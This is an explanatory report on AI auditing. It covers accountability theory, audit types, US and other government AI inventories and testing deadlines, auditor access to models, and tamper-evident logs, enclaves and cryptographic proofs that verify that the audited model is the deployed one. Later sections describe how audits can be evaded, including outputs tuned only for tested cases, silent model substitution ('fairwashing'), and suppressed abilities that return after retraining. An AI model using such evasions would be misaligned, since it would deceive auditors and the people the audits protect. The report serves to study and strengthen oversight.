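# Inspecting, testing and auditing AI systems: what the requirements mean and what audit regimes have delivered

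## What it means for an AI system to be inspectable, testable and accountable

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against written criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Accountants and safety inspectors have worked this way since the nineteenth century, and lawmakers have now extended the method to software that screens job applicants, to large online platforms and to the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their rules tend to combine three requirements that a system can meet independently of one another: outsiders can examine it (inspectability), someone can measure what it does (testability) and someone answers for it (accountability).

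The demand for AI audits grew out of research on discrimination, in which social scientists sent two testers who differed only in ethnicity to the same landlord and recorded how each was treated. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues proposed testing algorithms in a similar way, as Kun recounts in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025). Two years later, the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in the scores of COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists that investigation among the incidents that led to calls for audits. Legal duties followed, including New York City's 2021 law on hiring software and the European Union's requirement for yearly audits of large platforms. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according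 to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), though another firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), gives January 2028 as the start of the audit duty. California followed in September with two laws on auditors.

### One loan scorer, four ways

In a hypothetical case, a bank buys software that scores loan applications from 0 to 100, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 60.

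Suppose the developer of a bank's loan-scoring software gives outsiders everything it has, including the design notes, a description of the training data and a log of every version. The system is inspectable, but an examiner still couldn't tell whether the scores are any good, because nobody set a limit on how often the software may reject people who would have repaid, and the bank keeps no record of whether its borrowers repaid.

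Now suppose the developer keeps its files private but commits to a criterion that two applications differing only in the applicant's age must score within two points of each other. It also lets anyone submit made-up applications through an interface. Testers submit 5,000 pairs and find that the older applicant scores nine points lower on average. Another team repeats the test and gets the same result. The system is testable, although it failed this test. The testers cannot tell whether somebody wrote a rule about age into the software or the software picked up a pattern from old lending decisions. They also cannot tell whether the bank runs the same version they tested.

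Even if the files are open, the test is repeatable and the nine-point gap is published, the bank may carry on as before. Nobody is accountable for the gap if no regulator has the power to ask why it exists, no contract obliges the developer to fix the fault, and the refused applicants never hear of the test.

A system can also be accountable without being inspectable or testable. A regulator may have the power to summon and fine the bank even though the bank has no records to show and cannot rerun the old software. The bank must still answer the regulator's questions, but the regulator cannot check the answers.

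Verma and colleagues use a single term, auditability, for much of what the first two properties cover, namely the documentation, traceable data and logs that let an independent assessor check a system against set standards. They distinguish auditability from explainability. An assessor can establish that the loan scorer breaks its two-point limit even if no one can explain how it produced a particular score.

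### Accountability as a relationship

Of the three terms, "accountable" is used most loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens complained that accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined it as a relationship between two parties, which he called the actor and the forum. The actor must account for its conduct to the forum and defend it, the forum can question the actor and judge what it did, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but much of the literature on AI has adopted his definition.

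In the loan case, the bank is the actor and a financial regulator could be the forum. The bank has to report how many people it refused and on what grounds. The regulator can then question the bank about the nine-point gap. Finally, the regulator reaches a judgement, and the bank may have to pay a fine or change the software.

Scholars disagreed over whether the definition should include the possibility of sanctions, since some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens included it because, even if the forum never uses it, that possibility separates being held to account from giving out information voluntarily. His definition refers to "consequences" because "sanctions" seemed too legal a word. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still secure redress, and bad publicity can end a career. The forum also doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. A public audit office, for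 example, exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Most AI auditors are in the same position. They can establish that the loan scorer fails its test, but somebody else has to make the bank act.

This is why publishing information is not enough. A bank that posts its test results online has informed the public, but Bovens points out that this kind of transparency need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Publication has practical limits too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, that many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Public documents also rarely let a reader judge whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Keeping records can fall short in the same way. According to *Accountability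 Capture* (2025), records support accountability when they help someone give an account to a forum, which a log that no forum can call for does not do.

There is less agreement about who should sit in the forum. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party to Bovens's actor and forum, often with a court to arbitrate when people contest a harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) goes further and gives a place in the forum to almost anyone harmed through blameworthy action, so a wrongly refused applicant would have a right to an explanation. Kun often describes the AI itself as the actor that owes an account, but has a responsible party answer the forum's questions. For now a responsible party has to answer, because a loan scorer cannot pay a fine. The actor is therefore the developer that built the system or the deployer that uses it, and if a regime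 does not specify which of them must answer, each can blame the other.

### Audits and their neighbours

An evaluation is any measurement of what a system does, by anyone, with or without a pass mark. Running the 5,000 pairs is one example. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation from verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as that the developer trained the scorer on two million past loans. An audit may include both.

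An assessment is an audit only if its criteria are set beforehand. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for checking products and organisations, the auditor gathers information and evaluates it objectively against predefined requirements. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) says the criteria should also be public, standardised, and exact enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on the evidence available. "Scores must stay within two points" is exact enough, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether a nine-point gap violates "The software should treat applicants fairly".

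Assurance is any work that gives other people justified confidence in a claim. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, and warns that without standards this work amounts to advice rather than assurance.

In ISO/IEC usage, a developer that vouches for its own product issues a declaration, while a third party that vouches for it issues a certification. Accreditation attests that the certifying body is competent and impartial. The standard uses "conformity assessment" to cover all of this, but product regulators use the term more narrowly, for the procedure that shows a product meets its legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. A conformity assessment may therefore involve no one outside the developer.

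Sources use conflicting labels for who does the work. Suppose the loan scorer's developer pays an accounting firm to audit the system. Under the ISO/IEC scheme, first-party work comes from whoever provides the product, second-party work from someone with an interest in using it (here the bank), and third-party work from someone independent of the provider who has no such interest. The accounting firm is a third party if it is independent, but if the developer controls the work, it is first-party work. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would class the same firm as a second party, because it reserves "third party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call it an external auditor and keep "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the company did not hire. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that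 investigations by journalists and academics are not conventionally considered audits, so ProPublica's work on COMPAS is an audit under some definitions and not under others.

Readers therefore learn rather little from the phrase "independent third-party audit" on a company's website. The ISO/IEC sense at least separates the assessor's relationship to the system from the question of who pays the assessor. A third party in this sense is an assessor who did not build the system and does not sell or use it.

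### Auditing behaviour and auditing procedure

An auditor can examine what a system does (a behaviour audit) or how an organisation runs it (a procedure audit). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) similarly separates technical audits, which look at a system's inputs and outputs, from compliance audits, which check whether a development team has completed the required processes or met the relevant rules. For the loan scorer, the 5,000 paired applications are the core of a behaviour audit. A procedure audit would start at the developer's offices, where the auditor would ask whether anyone checked the training data for errors, who approved the release and what they had seen, and where complaints go.

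Outsiders can sometimes audit an AI system's behaviour without the company's help if they have access to its inputs and outputs. Their results apply only to the applications they thought to test and the version they tested, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They also describe what they call an abstraction error, in which someone tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation's risk. Even a flawless test of a model does not show whether a thief could copy it from the company's servers.

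A procedure audit can address such questions, but it can also find no fault while the system does harm. The bank might follow its manual exactly and still mark older applicants down by nine points. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, published by the think tank German Marshall Fund, describes a similar case. Under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Google submitted an outside assessment of its privacy programme that suggested perfect compliance. The assessors had measured the company against its own goals. During the period the assessment covered, courts had ruled against several of Google's services, in some cases suggesting breaches of federal wiretapping law.

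New York City's hiring law requires an audit of the software's behaviour that compares how often it selects people from different groups. The newer state laws focus more on procedure. California's two statutes define a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In Illinois, auditors will check whether developers followed their own published safety frameworks, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains in *Show Your Work* (2026).

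A company audited against its own framework can pass easily if it promises little. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, recommends that auditors apply substantive criteria, developed with wide consultation, regardless of what the developer has claimed. The Illinois approach is perhaps defensible as a start, because a published promise gives auditors something definite to check and there are still few agreed standards for the largest models, but it makes the wording of that promise very important.

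### The steps of an audit regime

Behind any single audit stands a regime, the set of rules that makes audits happen and gives them effect. Its steps come in a fixed order:

1. Decide what is covered: list the systems and settle which of them the duty reaches.
2. Give access: let the auditor see the records, the model or the staff that the questions call for.
3. Test the system or the organisation against the criteria.
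4. Report the conclusion to people who can use it.
5. Act on it: fix the fault, or make the responsible party fix it.

Kun describes a longer version by Ojewale and colleagues, who interviewed experts and reviewed 435 audit-related tools. The first of their seven stages is discovering that there is an AI system to examine, which is often unclear from outside. The last is what they call audit advocacy, in which auditors present the results to an audience in the hope of change. Advocacy is the only option auditors have left when no forum is ready to act. Kun's own model ends with updates to the AI, because Kun sees punishing past conduct only as a means to better conduct later.

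Each step depends on the ones before it, so one failure can make all the later steps useless. The bank might call its score "advisory", although staff follow it nearly every time, and so keep it off the list of covered systems. The developer might choose which 500 past applications the auditor sees, or the criterion might be so loose that a nine-point gap passes. In each case, the later steps can still go ahead and end in a signed report, but the refused applicants are no better off.

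They may be worse off, because the bank can now advertise the audit. The German Marshall Fund calls this audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. A company uses a weak audit to look accountable, and the false assurance draws attention away from the harm. One of the Fund's examples is HireVue, which marketed its hiring software as having passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the scope of their work, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Honest audits can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the more limited job the auditors took on.

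A company can also commission a candid audit and then not adopt all of its proposals. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The auditors' final 89-page report, published in July 2020, described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them. According to the German Marshall Fund, there was no mechanism to make the company do more.

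## Listing the systems and deciding which must be checked

An auditor can test only the systems that somebody has disclosed, and large organisations often have no full list of the AI systems they use. The IRS, the US tax agency, listed 126 uses of AI in its inventory in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, found that the inventory left out several AI tools that the IRS had under contract to help build criminal cases (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

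A regime has to find out which systems exist before it decides which ones need testing, so its inventory should be longer than its list of systems to test. If owners report only the systems they consider risky, outsiders can't see or dispute what was left out. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for US agencies, requires the broader list. Under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies must list every use of AI from planning to retirement, whether they built or bought it, and should include a use when in doubt. They may report 20 everyday uses, such as transcribing meetings, in bulk. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies need not report, and most research is exempt.

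### Four rules applied to one score

Suppose a city uses software, like a system Amsterdam piloted, to pick welfare claims for fraud checks. The city trained it on past fraud cases. Each quarter the software scores 40,000 claims from 0 to 100, and investigators check the 1,000 with the highest scores. They ask those households for bank statements and may suspend payments in the meantime. Investigators always make the final decision on whether there was fraud, and they find it in 150 cases. Lawmakers have four main ways to decide whether such a system needs testing: by its use, by its role in a decision, by the size of the model or company, or by the owner's judgement of its impact.

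A list of uses gives a clear answer if the use is on it. The EU AI Act and the rules for US agencies' own AI both include such a list. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from OMB's director, names 15 categories of use that agencies should presume to be "high-impact" when AI is a principal basis for what they do. One is detecting fraud against government services, which is what the welfare score is used for. A list that mentioned only decisions about eligibility might not cover the score, because the city uses it to choose whom to investigate and an investigator decides what happens next. Lists also omit uses their drafters did not foresee, and owners can escape them by describing a system differently, for instance as a tool for managing caseloads.

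The city could also argue that the score isn't AI, because Vought's definition leaves out software that follows only rules written by people. If officials replaced the trained model with a points table they wrote themselves, with 20 points for a recent change of address and 30 for irregular income, the score would fall outside the federal definition even if investigators were sent to the same 1,000 households.

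Under a rule based on the system's role, whether a system must be checked depends on how much the decision relies on it. For US agencies, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. Whether the welfare score meets this test depends on which decision is meant. The score is the whole basis for choosing the 1,000 households, but it may play little part in the findings against the 150. The city has good reason to say that the finding is the decision that matters, because it can then point to the investigator who reads each file. But that investigator never sees the other 39,000 claims and cannot correct the choice of whom to check.

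The Small Business Administration (SBA) had a dispute of this kind over a pilot model for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the SBA's inspector general found the pilot missing from the agency's inventory and considered it high-impact. Managers replied that it did not qualify, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent.

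The federal personnel office, OPM, has made the role test easier to avoid. In August 2026 it advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning before adopting the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, as saying that agencies had too often assumed any AI in hiring fell under the strict rules. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can greatly affect who gets the job without having to be tested.

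Taken literally, OPM's condition is demanding because someone has to go through the data behind each recommendation, and agencies may not have enough staff to do that. An Agriculture Department official has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An office in that position can hardly use human review as its reason for skipping the tests.

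Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's version of the rules, would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That is much easier to establish, and the welfare score would clearly qualify. But a wider rule covers more systems, including some that matter little, and staff must spend time on each one.

Size is easier to check than use or role because it is measured in numbers. Laws on frontier developers set thresholds of computing power and sometimes revenue. The welfare score falls far below any of them, since a city could train such a model on an ordinary office computer. Size is a rough guide to what a model might be able to do, but a small model can do a lot of harm when a government applies it to everyone on benefits. If the city replaced its score with a large chatbot, the law would apply to the chatbot's developer,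 whose auditors would have no particular reason to look at welfare claims. Companies near a threshold can also stay just below it.

The remaining option is to ask the owner how much harm the system could do. The welfare department understands its fraud score better than any outsider, but it has to pay for the tests, so it could write that a fraud check is routine and that most households lose nothing by it. New York City's hiring law leaves employers similar discretion over whether their software counts. Vought's memo limits this discretion somewhat. An official who decides that a listed use is not high-impact must document that decision for the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse it, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. Owners can still exempt their own systems, but they leave a record that others can challenge.

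### US agencies and the April 2026 deadline

The federal rules combine a list, a role test and the owner's judgement. Agencies applied them to the 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventories and marked 445 as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445.

The totals are a poor measure of how fast use is growing. Government Executive puts the increase over 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, because they start from different totals for 2024. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects, as a spokeswoman explained in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The entries have had errors from the start. For fiscal year 2022,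 GAO found complete information from only five of 20 agencies. When GAO checked two cybersecurity entries at the Department of Homeland Security, it found that one was not AI.

For each high-impact system, an agency must run tests before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone at the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment. The agency must also monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, and offer the people affected a human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to do this or stop using the system. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work, and pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt.

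Shortly before the deadline, Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information. MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025* reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact systems had a finished impact assessment by then. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies after the deadline what they had done and compared their answers with the updated inventories.

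| Agency | High-impact systems after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed systems; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | Reported one system, which complied; said it had paused or ended any that did not |
| NASA | Reported one system, with its independent review unfinished |
| State | Retired one pilot; the entries for two other systems had no information on appeals |
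| Energy | Relabelled two deployed systems as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one system; another had not met all the requirements |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no update |

Agencies, especially Veterans Affairs, produced a lot of paperwork to meet the deadline. The quality of their tests is harder to judge because most of the inventory's risk questions are multiple choice, so an agency can report that it tested a system before deployment without publishing the result.

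Waivers were rare. The Energy Department had one for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that it had not even classed as high-impact. Under the previous year's rules, OMB had granted year-long extensions for 206 systems, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. Agencies may have needed fewer waivers in 2026 because relabelling a system as not high-impact removes the testing requirement with less work. A waiver requires a written risk assessment and a new certification every year.

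By April, agencies had determined that 110 uses they had presumed to be high-impact were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings researcher who analysed the inventories, told FedScoop that a common reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called that definition "extremely narrow". Still, most systems that Brookings could trace from one year to the next kept their status. Of those that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 remained high-impact and 32 did not, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement.

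Homeland Security posted its update in July, three months late. The update filled in most of the missing safeguard details, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes some odd changes. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the safeguard details it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool in operation since September 2025 back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the rules.

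The department had also retired three high-impact systems since January. One was Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since 2019 to rate immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Wirtschafter guessed that it hadn't helped ICE as the agency intended, so the testing rule may have had nothing to do with its retirement.

Officials mostly blame gaps on a lack of staff and records. The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, although it had used a machine-learning tool against loan fraud since 2021. Its officials could not determine why earlier inventories never appeared and cited missing documentation and staff turnover, according to another GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At the IRS, one research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. Agencies that sought extensions under the earlier rules had trouble arranging independent evaluations. These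 constraints are real, but Anex-Ries points out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

### New York City and New York State

New York City's agencies have had more freedom to decide what counts as AI. In 2023, auditors for the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined several of them. Officials at the Department of Buildings told the auditors that it had no AI policy because it did not use AI. According to The Forum, however, the department allowed its facade inspectors to use AI tools to find defects and did not require them to report that use.

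DiNapoli's follow-up, published on August 27, 2026, found that the city had partially implemented all three of the 2023 recommendations but still lacked an agreed definition of AI, requirements for approving AI tools and a complete inventory, according to Smart Cities Dive. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools and that risk assessments could be voluntary. A city spokesman replied that the annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools, though a list with a record number of tools can still be incomplete. Under laws passed in 2025, a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, will assess the tools and take public complaints. The city has budgeted six positions for the office but has announced little else about it.

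At state level, DiNapoli's auditors found that none of the four agencies they examined kept a formal AI inventory. NYPPL's *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a series* (2025), a legal blog's copy of the audit summary, gives two examples of confusion about what counts as AI. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight because it did not consider the software AI, although the state's definition expressly covers systems that make recommendations from images. The Office for the Aging was unsure whether its talking companion for lonely people counted as AI, which it did.

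The state published its first inventory that December. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that the inventory listed 19 programs from 13 of roughly 100 agencies and still omitted the facial recognition software. The State Police were also missing, although contract records show that they use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service that another state agency listed. Dru Rai, who directs the state's technology office, conceded that 19 seemed low and guessed that agencies had withheld some systems for safety or privacy reasons.

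Part of the problem is the wording. New York asks agencies to report AI that "directly impacts the public", and Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that agencies could reasonably disagree about whether this covers software that flags cases for investigation. Two departments could therefore differ in good faith over whether to list the welfare score. In June 2026 the state narrowed the reporting duty from "state entities" to "state agencies" and left agencies to assess risks largely on their own. California, which also relies on its agencies' reports, recorded no high-risk uses for 2025.

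### Britain, Canada and the Netherlands

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has a wider role test than the American one. It covers tools that deal with the public directly and tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, so the welfare score would need a record. The government made the standard mandatory for its departments in February 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee noted in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that there were only 33 records by January 2025.

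Canada tries to constrain the owner's judgement with a questionnaire. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department answers set questions about a system, such as whom it affects and whether the effects are reversible, and the answers determine an impact level from one to four. Higher levels bring stricter duties, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. The department fills in the form itself but must publish the result, so outsiders can dispute individual answers. In April 2024 the government's portal held only 18 assessments, while a register compiled by Joanna Redden of Western University listed 303 automated tools in federal use. Some of the difference arises because the directive excludes systems that predate April 2020. In November 2025 the government launched a broader register with more than 400 systems.

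The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's public spending watchdog, surveyed 70 public bodies for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), and they reported 433 AI systems. Only about 5% of these systems were in the national algorithm register, and the bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433. Two years earlier, the court had checked the governance, data, privacy and security of nine government algorithms. Three met all the basic requirements. The six that failed included the police's system for predicting where crime would occur, which the police had never checked for bias.

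## Giving an inspector access to records, models and staff

An inspector can learn from an inventory that a system exists, but needs access to the system to check the owner's claims about it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers of the most capable models still decide how much access to give. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes four main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor submits inputs and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access lets the auditor retrain the model and examine all of it, including its weights (the numbers learned in training) and activations (the intermediate values computed while producing an answer). Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training data, source code and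 the developer's own test results.

Take the loan scorer again, with its pass mark of 60 and its two-point limit on the effect of age.

| What the inspector gets | What it can verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the developer promised and claims to have tested | Whether the claims are true |
| Queries to the live system | That scores break the two-point limit | Why they do, and what happens with inputs nobody tried |
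| Output probabilities | Small differences that a rounded score hides | What causes them |
| Weights and internals | Which inputs move the score | Which data taught the model to do this, and whether the bank runs this copy |
| Training data | Whether past lending decisions were skewed | What the model learned from them |
| Logs | What the software and the staff did in a particular case | Cases nobody logged, and edits to the log |
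| Incident reports | Which faults the company noticed and how it responded | Faults it missed or kept quiet about |
| Interviews with staff | Who approved the release, and how loan officers really use the score | Whether people remember correctly and answer candidly |

An inspector with one of the deeper kinds of access doesn't automatically have the others. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that white-box access usually excludes the training data. A developer could also share all of a model's weights without providing any logs.

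Sources disagree somewhat about how much an auditor can learn from queries alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence of how the specific system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues put more weight on its limits, since auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A system may also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for only the tested cases. Both positions seem right, because queries are enough to prove that the loan scorer breaks its age limit but are poor evidence that it has no other fault.

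Testing a model through queries also has practical problems. Brundage and colleagues report that providers of large models set very low limits on the number of requests, update models during a test and, when their servers are busy, switch to weaker versions without telling the evaluator.

Output probabilities help an auditor find rare behaviour. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who asks 1,000 times will probably never see it, but one who can read the probability of that answer may need only a few queries. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input make a failure more likely, which is much faster than guessing. Developers often suppress harmful abilities without removing them, and retraining the model can reveal these. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of new examples brought such abilities back.

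Documents often contain less detail than an auditor would like. Verma and colleagues found that AI developers, who often work on several projects at once, tend to regard documentation as slow and optional. Interviews can fill some of the gaps. For example, a loan officer might mention that nobody has overruled a supposedly advisory score in a year, which the inspector can then check against the log.

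### A refusal, eight months later

Suppose a 61-year-old applies for a loan in March, scores 57 and is turned down. In November she asks why. By then the developer has replaced the model twice, the bank has raised its threshold to 65 and she has paid off a credit card. If the bank simply scored her again, the result would describe a different model, a different rule and different finances. A proper answer depends on what the bank recorded in March:

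- **The input, exactly as the model received it.** The application form is not enough, because the software may also have used a credit report fetched that morning and figures it calculated from both.
- **The model version.** A version number helps only if someone kept a copy that still runs, along with the code that prepared the input.
- **The score.** An examiner who reruns the old model needs the original 57 to confirm that the rerun matches.
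- **The threshold on that day.** Without it, nobody can tell whether the bank followed its own rule.
- **The human action.** The log should identify who handled the case, what they saw and whether they departed from the score. A "reviewed" entry four seconds after the score appeared suggests that nobody read the file.

With all five, an examiner can run the March model on the March input and get 57 again. The examiner then changes only the age, to 35, and gets 66, a score at which the bank would have lent. Without the input or the old model, the bank could offer only a general description of what its software considers, which might be accurate but not explain this refusal.

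Few organisations seem ready for such a request. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems, but Verma and colleagues list poor logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI. Good logs also hold the financial details of everyone who applied, which the bank has to protect for as long as it keeps them.

### Logs that show when someone has changed them

The bank keeps the log and has the most to gain from changing it. After a complaint, an employee with access to the database could lower the score to 47 to make the refusal look clear-cut, or record a human review that never took place.

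*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand. A system's own account of what it did gets the lowest grade, 0. Logs that the provider controls get a 1, because the AI system can't alter them but the provider can. Records get a 2 if outsiders can detect any later change, and a 3 if special hardware also guards against false entries being made in the first place. By this standard, an auditor with full access to a model's files may still have weak evidence, because nothing shows that the files are genuine.

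To reach grade 2, the bank can use a hash, a short value calculated from a record. Changing one digit of the record changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different record with the same hash. At the end of each day, the bank builds a structure called a Merkle tree by hashing every decision, then hashing the results in pairs until a single value remains. The bank sends this final value to an outside body such as the regulator, which learns nothing about the applicants from it.

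In November the bank hands over the March record with the neighbouring fingerprints needed to recalculate that day's value, about ten if the bank made 1,000 decisions that day. If anyone has changed the 57 to a 47, the recalculated value will not match the one the regulator holds. The regulator can therefore detect that the bank has altered or destroyed a record, though it cannot prevent this.

This protects a record only from the moment the bank sends off the day's value. If a loan officer entered a false review in March, the log preserves the false entry. A record can also be unaltered but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of 3,413 web addresses whose operator had to exclude 82 because its tool might have read only part of the page. A fingerprint of a partly read page can be correct and still cover only that part. They therefore want each important record to state whether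 the observation finished, what population it came from and what its makers left out. A bank could also give each applicant a signed receipt at the time of the decision, so that anyone missing from the log could prove the omission.

### Whether the audited model is the one in use

A provider could show auditors an unbiased model and use a biased one on its customers. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, call this fairwashing. The auditor's first defence is to hash the model file during the audit and later compare that hash with the hash of the file on the provider's server. A match proves that the provider has the right file, but its software could still be loading another one.

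The auditor could also pose as a customer and check that the live system returns the same scores as the audited copy. This works fairly well for a scorer that always gives the same number for the same input. It works less well for chatbots, whose answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods based only on outputs often fail against realistic substitutions.

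**Trusted hardware** offers stronger evidence. Some chips can run software in a sealed area, called a secure enclave, that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the result with that key, so an outsider can check that the enclave is running the approved version. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this idea to public funding. The enclave signs each assessment of a grant application before releasing it, and a tamper-evident log stores the result.

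*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Google loaded the model into an enclave and AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, loaded secret test questions, and neither could see the other's material. The design adds less than 5% computing overhead. The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the design was meant to require, because they couldn't inspect all of its code and because Google's own services signed and verified the chip's report. The trial established only what ran inside the enclave during the test. To extend the guarantee to customers, Google would have to serve them from enclaves too. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that this kind of hardware protection does not extend to Google's own AI chips.

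**Cryptographic proofs** remove the need to trust a chip maker. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its model and attaches a proof to an output. Anyone can then check that the model produced that output from a particular input. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) works through a case similar to the loan scorer, where a lender proves to an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model without revealing the model. The auditor still has to check separately where the inputs came from.

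Proving a run of a small loan scorer should take a manageable amount of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that proves one run of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in 22 seconds on an ordinary server processor, and most loan scorers are much smaller than GPT-2.

Proofs for large models are still expensive, but the cost is falling quickly. A 2024 system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens (word fragments) from a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. This took 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text and cost about 6.4 cents. However, Sable's proofs leak information, and roughly 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights hidden and handles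 a model with 400 billion parameters. Song puts its cost at 71 to 93 times that of processing the same text normally, and by default each proof covers only one token of the answer.

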